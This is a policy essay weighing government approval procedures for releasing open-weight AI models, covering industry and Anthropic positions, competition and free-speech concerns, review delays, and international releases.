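Many companies argue that restricting open-weight models would do harm. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signatories including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI concede that a developer loses control of published weights. But they argue that open models strengthen competition and help defenders, and that premature restrictions would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". An article in Lawfare quotes a company that used an open-weight model on its own computers during a cyberattack and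 did in hours what would usually take days.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, CEO Dario Amodei denies wanting a ban and calls for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that open access always favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the company's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

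The worry about entrenchment is reasonable, because many developers of open models are challengers to the leading closed companies. A procedure that applied only to publication would burden them but not the leaders. Testing closed models to the same standard would reduce the unfairness, and exempting models that are no more dangerous than those already available would spare most small developers. Even with both changes, the strongest open models, which compete most directly with the leaders, would still need an extra approval.

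Giving governments this power also creates dangers. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists need open models to resist authoritarian rule, and a government could refuse a release for that reason. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Finnish procedure is a poor model for this because nobody can appeal against a decision in principle. A developer should be able to challenge a refusal in court and get a quick ruling.

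Delaying the release of an open-weight model would do more harm than delay did in Finland. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a UK AISI estimate from July 2026 that the cyber capabilities of leading open models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. If a review took six months, such a model would be 10 to 13 months behind by the time people could download it. Defenders who rely on open models would be worse off against attackers who had found a way to use newer closed ones. A procedure for AI would therefore need deadlines in weeks, which would leave little time for the hearings and local debate that made the Finnish decision more than a technical review.

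The hardest objection is that other countries can still release open-weight models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American open-weight releases. Even a perfect consent procedure in Washington or Brussels would not have stopped the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need China's agreement. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China shares the interest in preventing them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

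A national procedure would still achieve something when the country's own developer is ahead. If the US government refused to let a company release what would be the most dangerous open model in the world, and the next developer needed six months to match it, everyone would have six months to repair software or prepare in other ways. If an equally capable model were already public elsewhere, the refusal would achieve almost nothing and the country would lose the benefits of the release. So a government that adopted such a procedure should probably use it only for models well beyond what anyone can already download, and try to persuade the few other countries that can build them to do the same.
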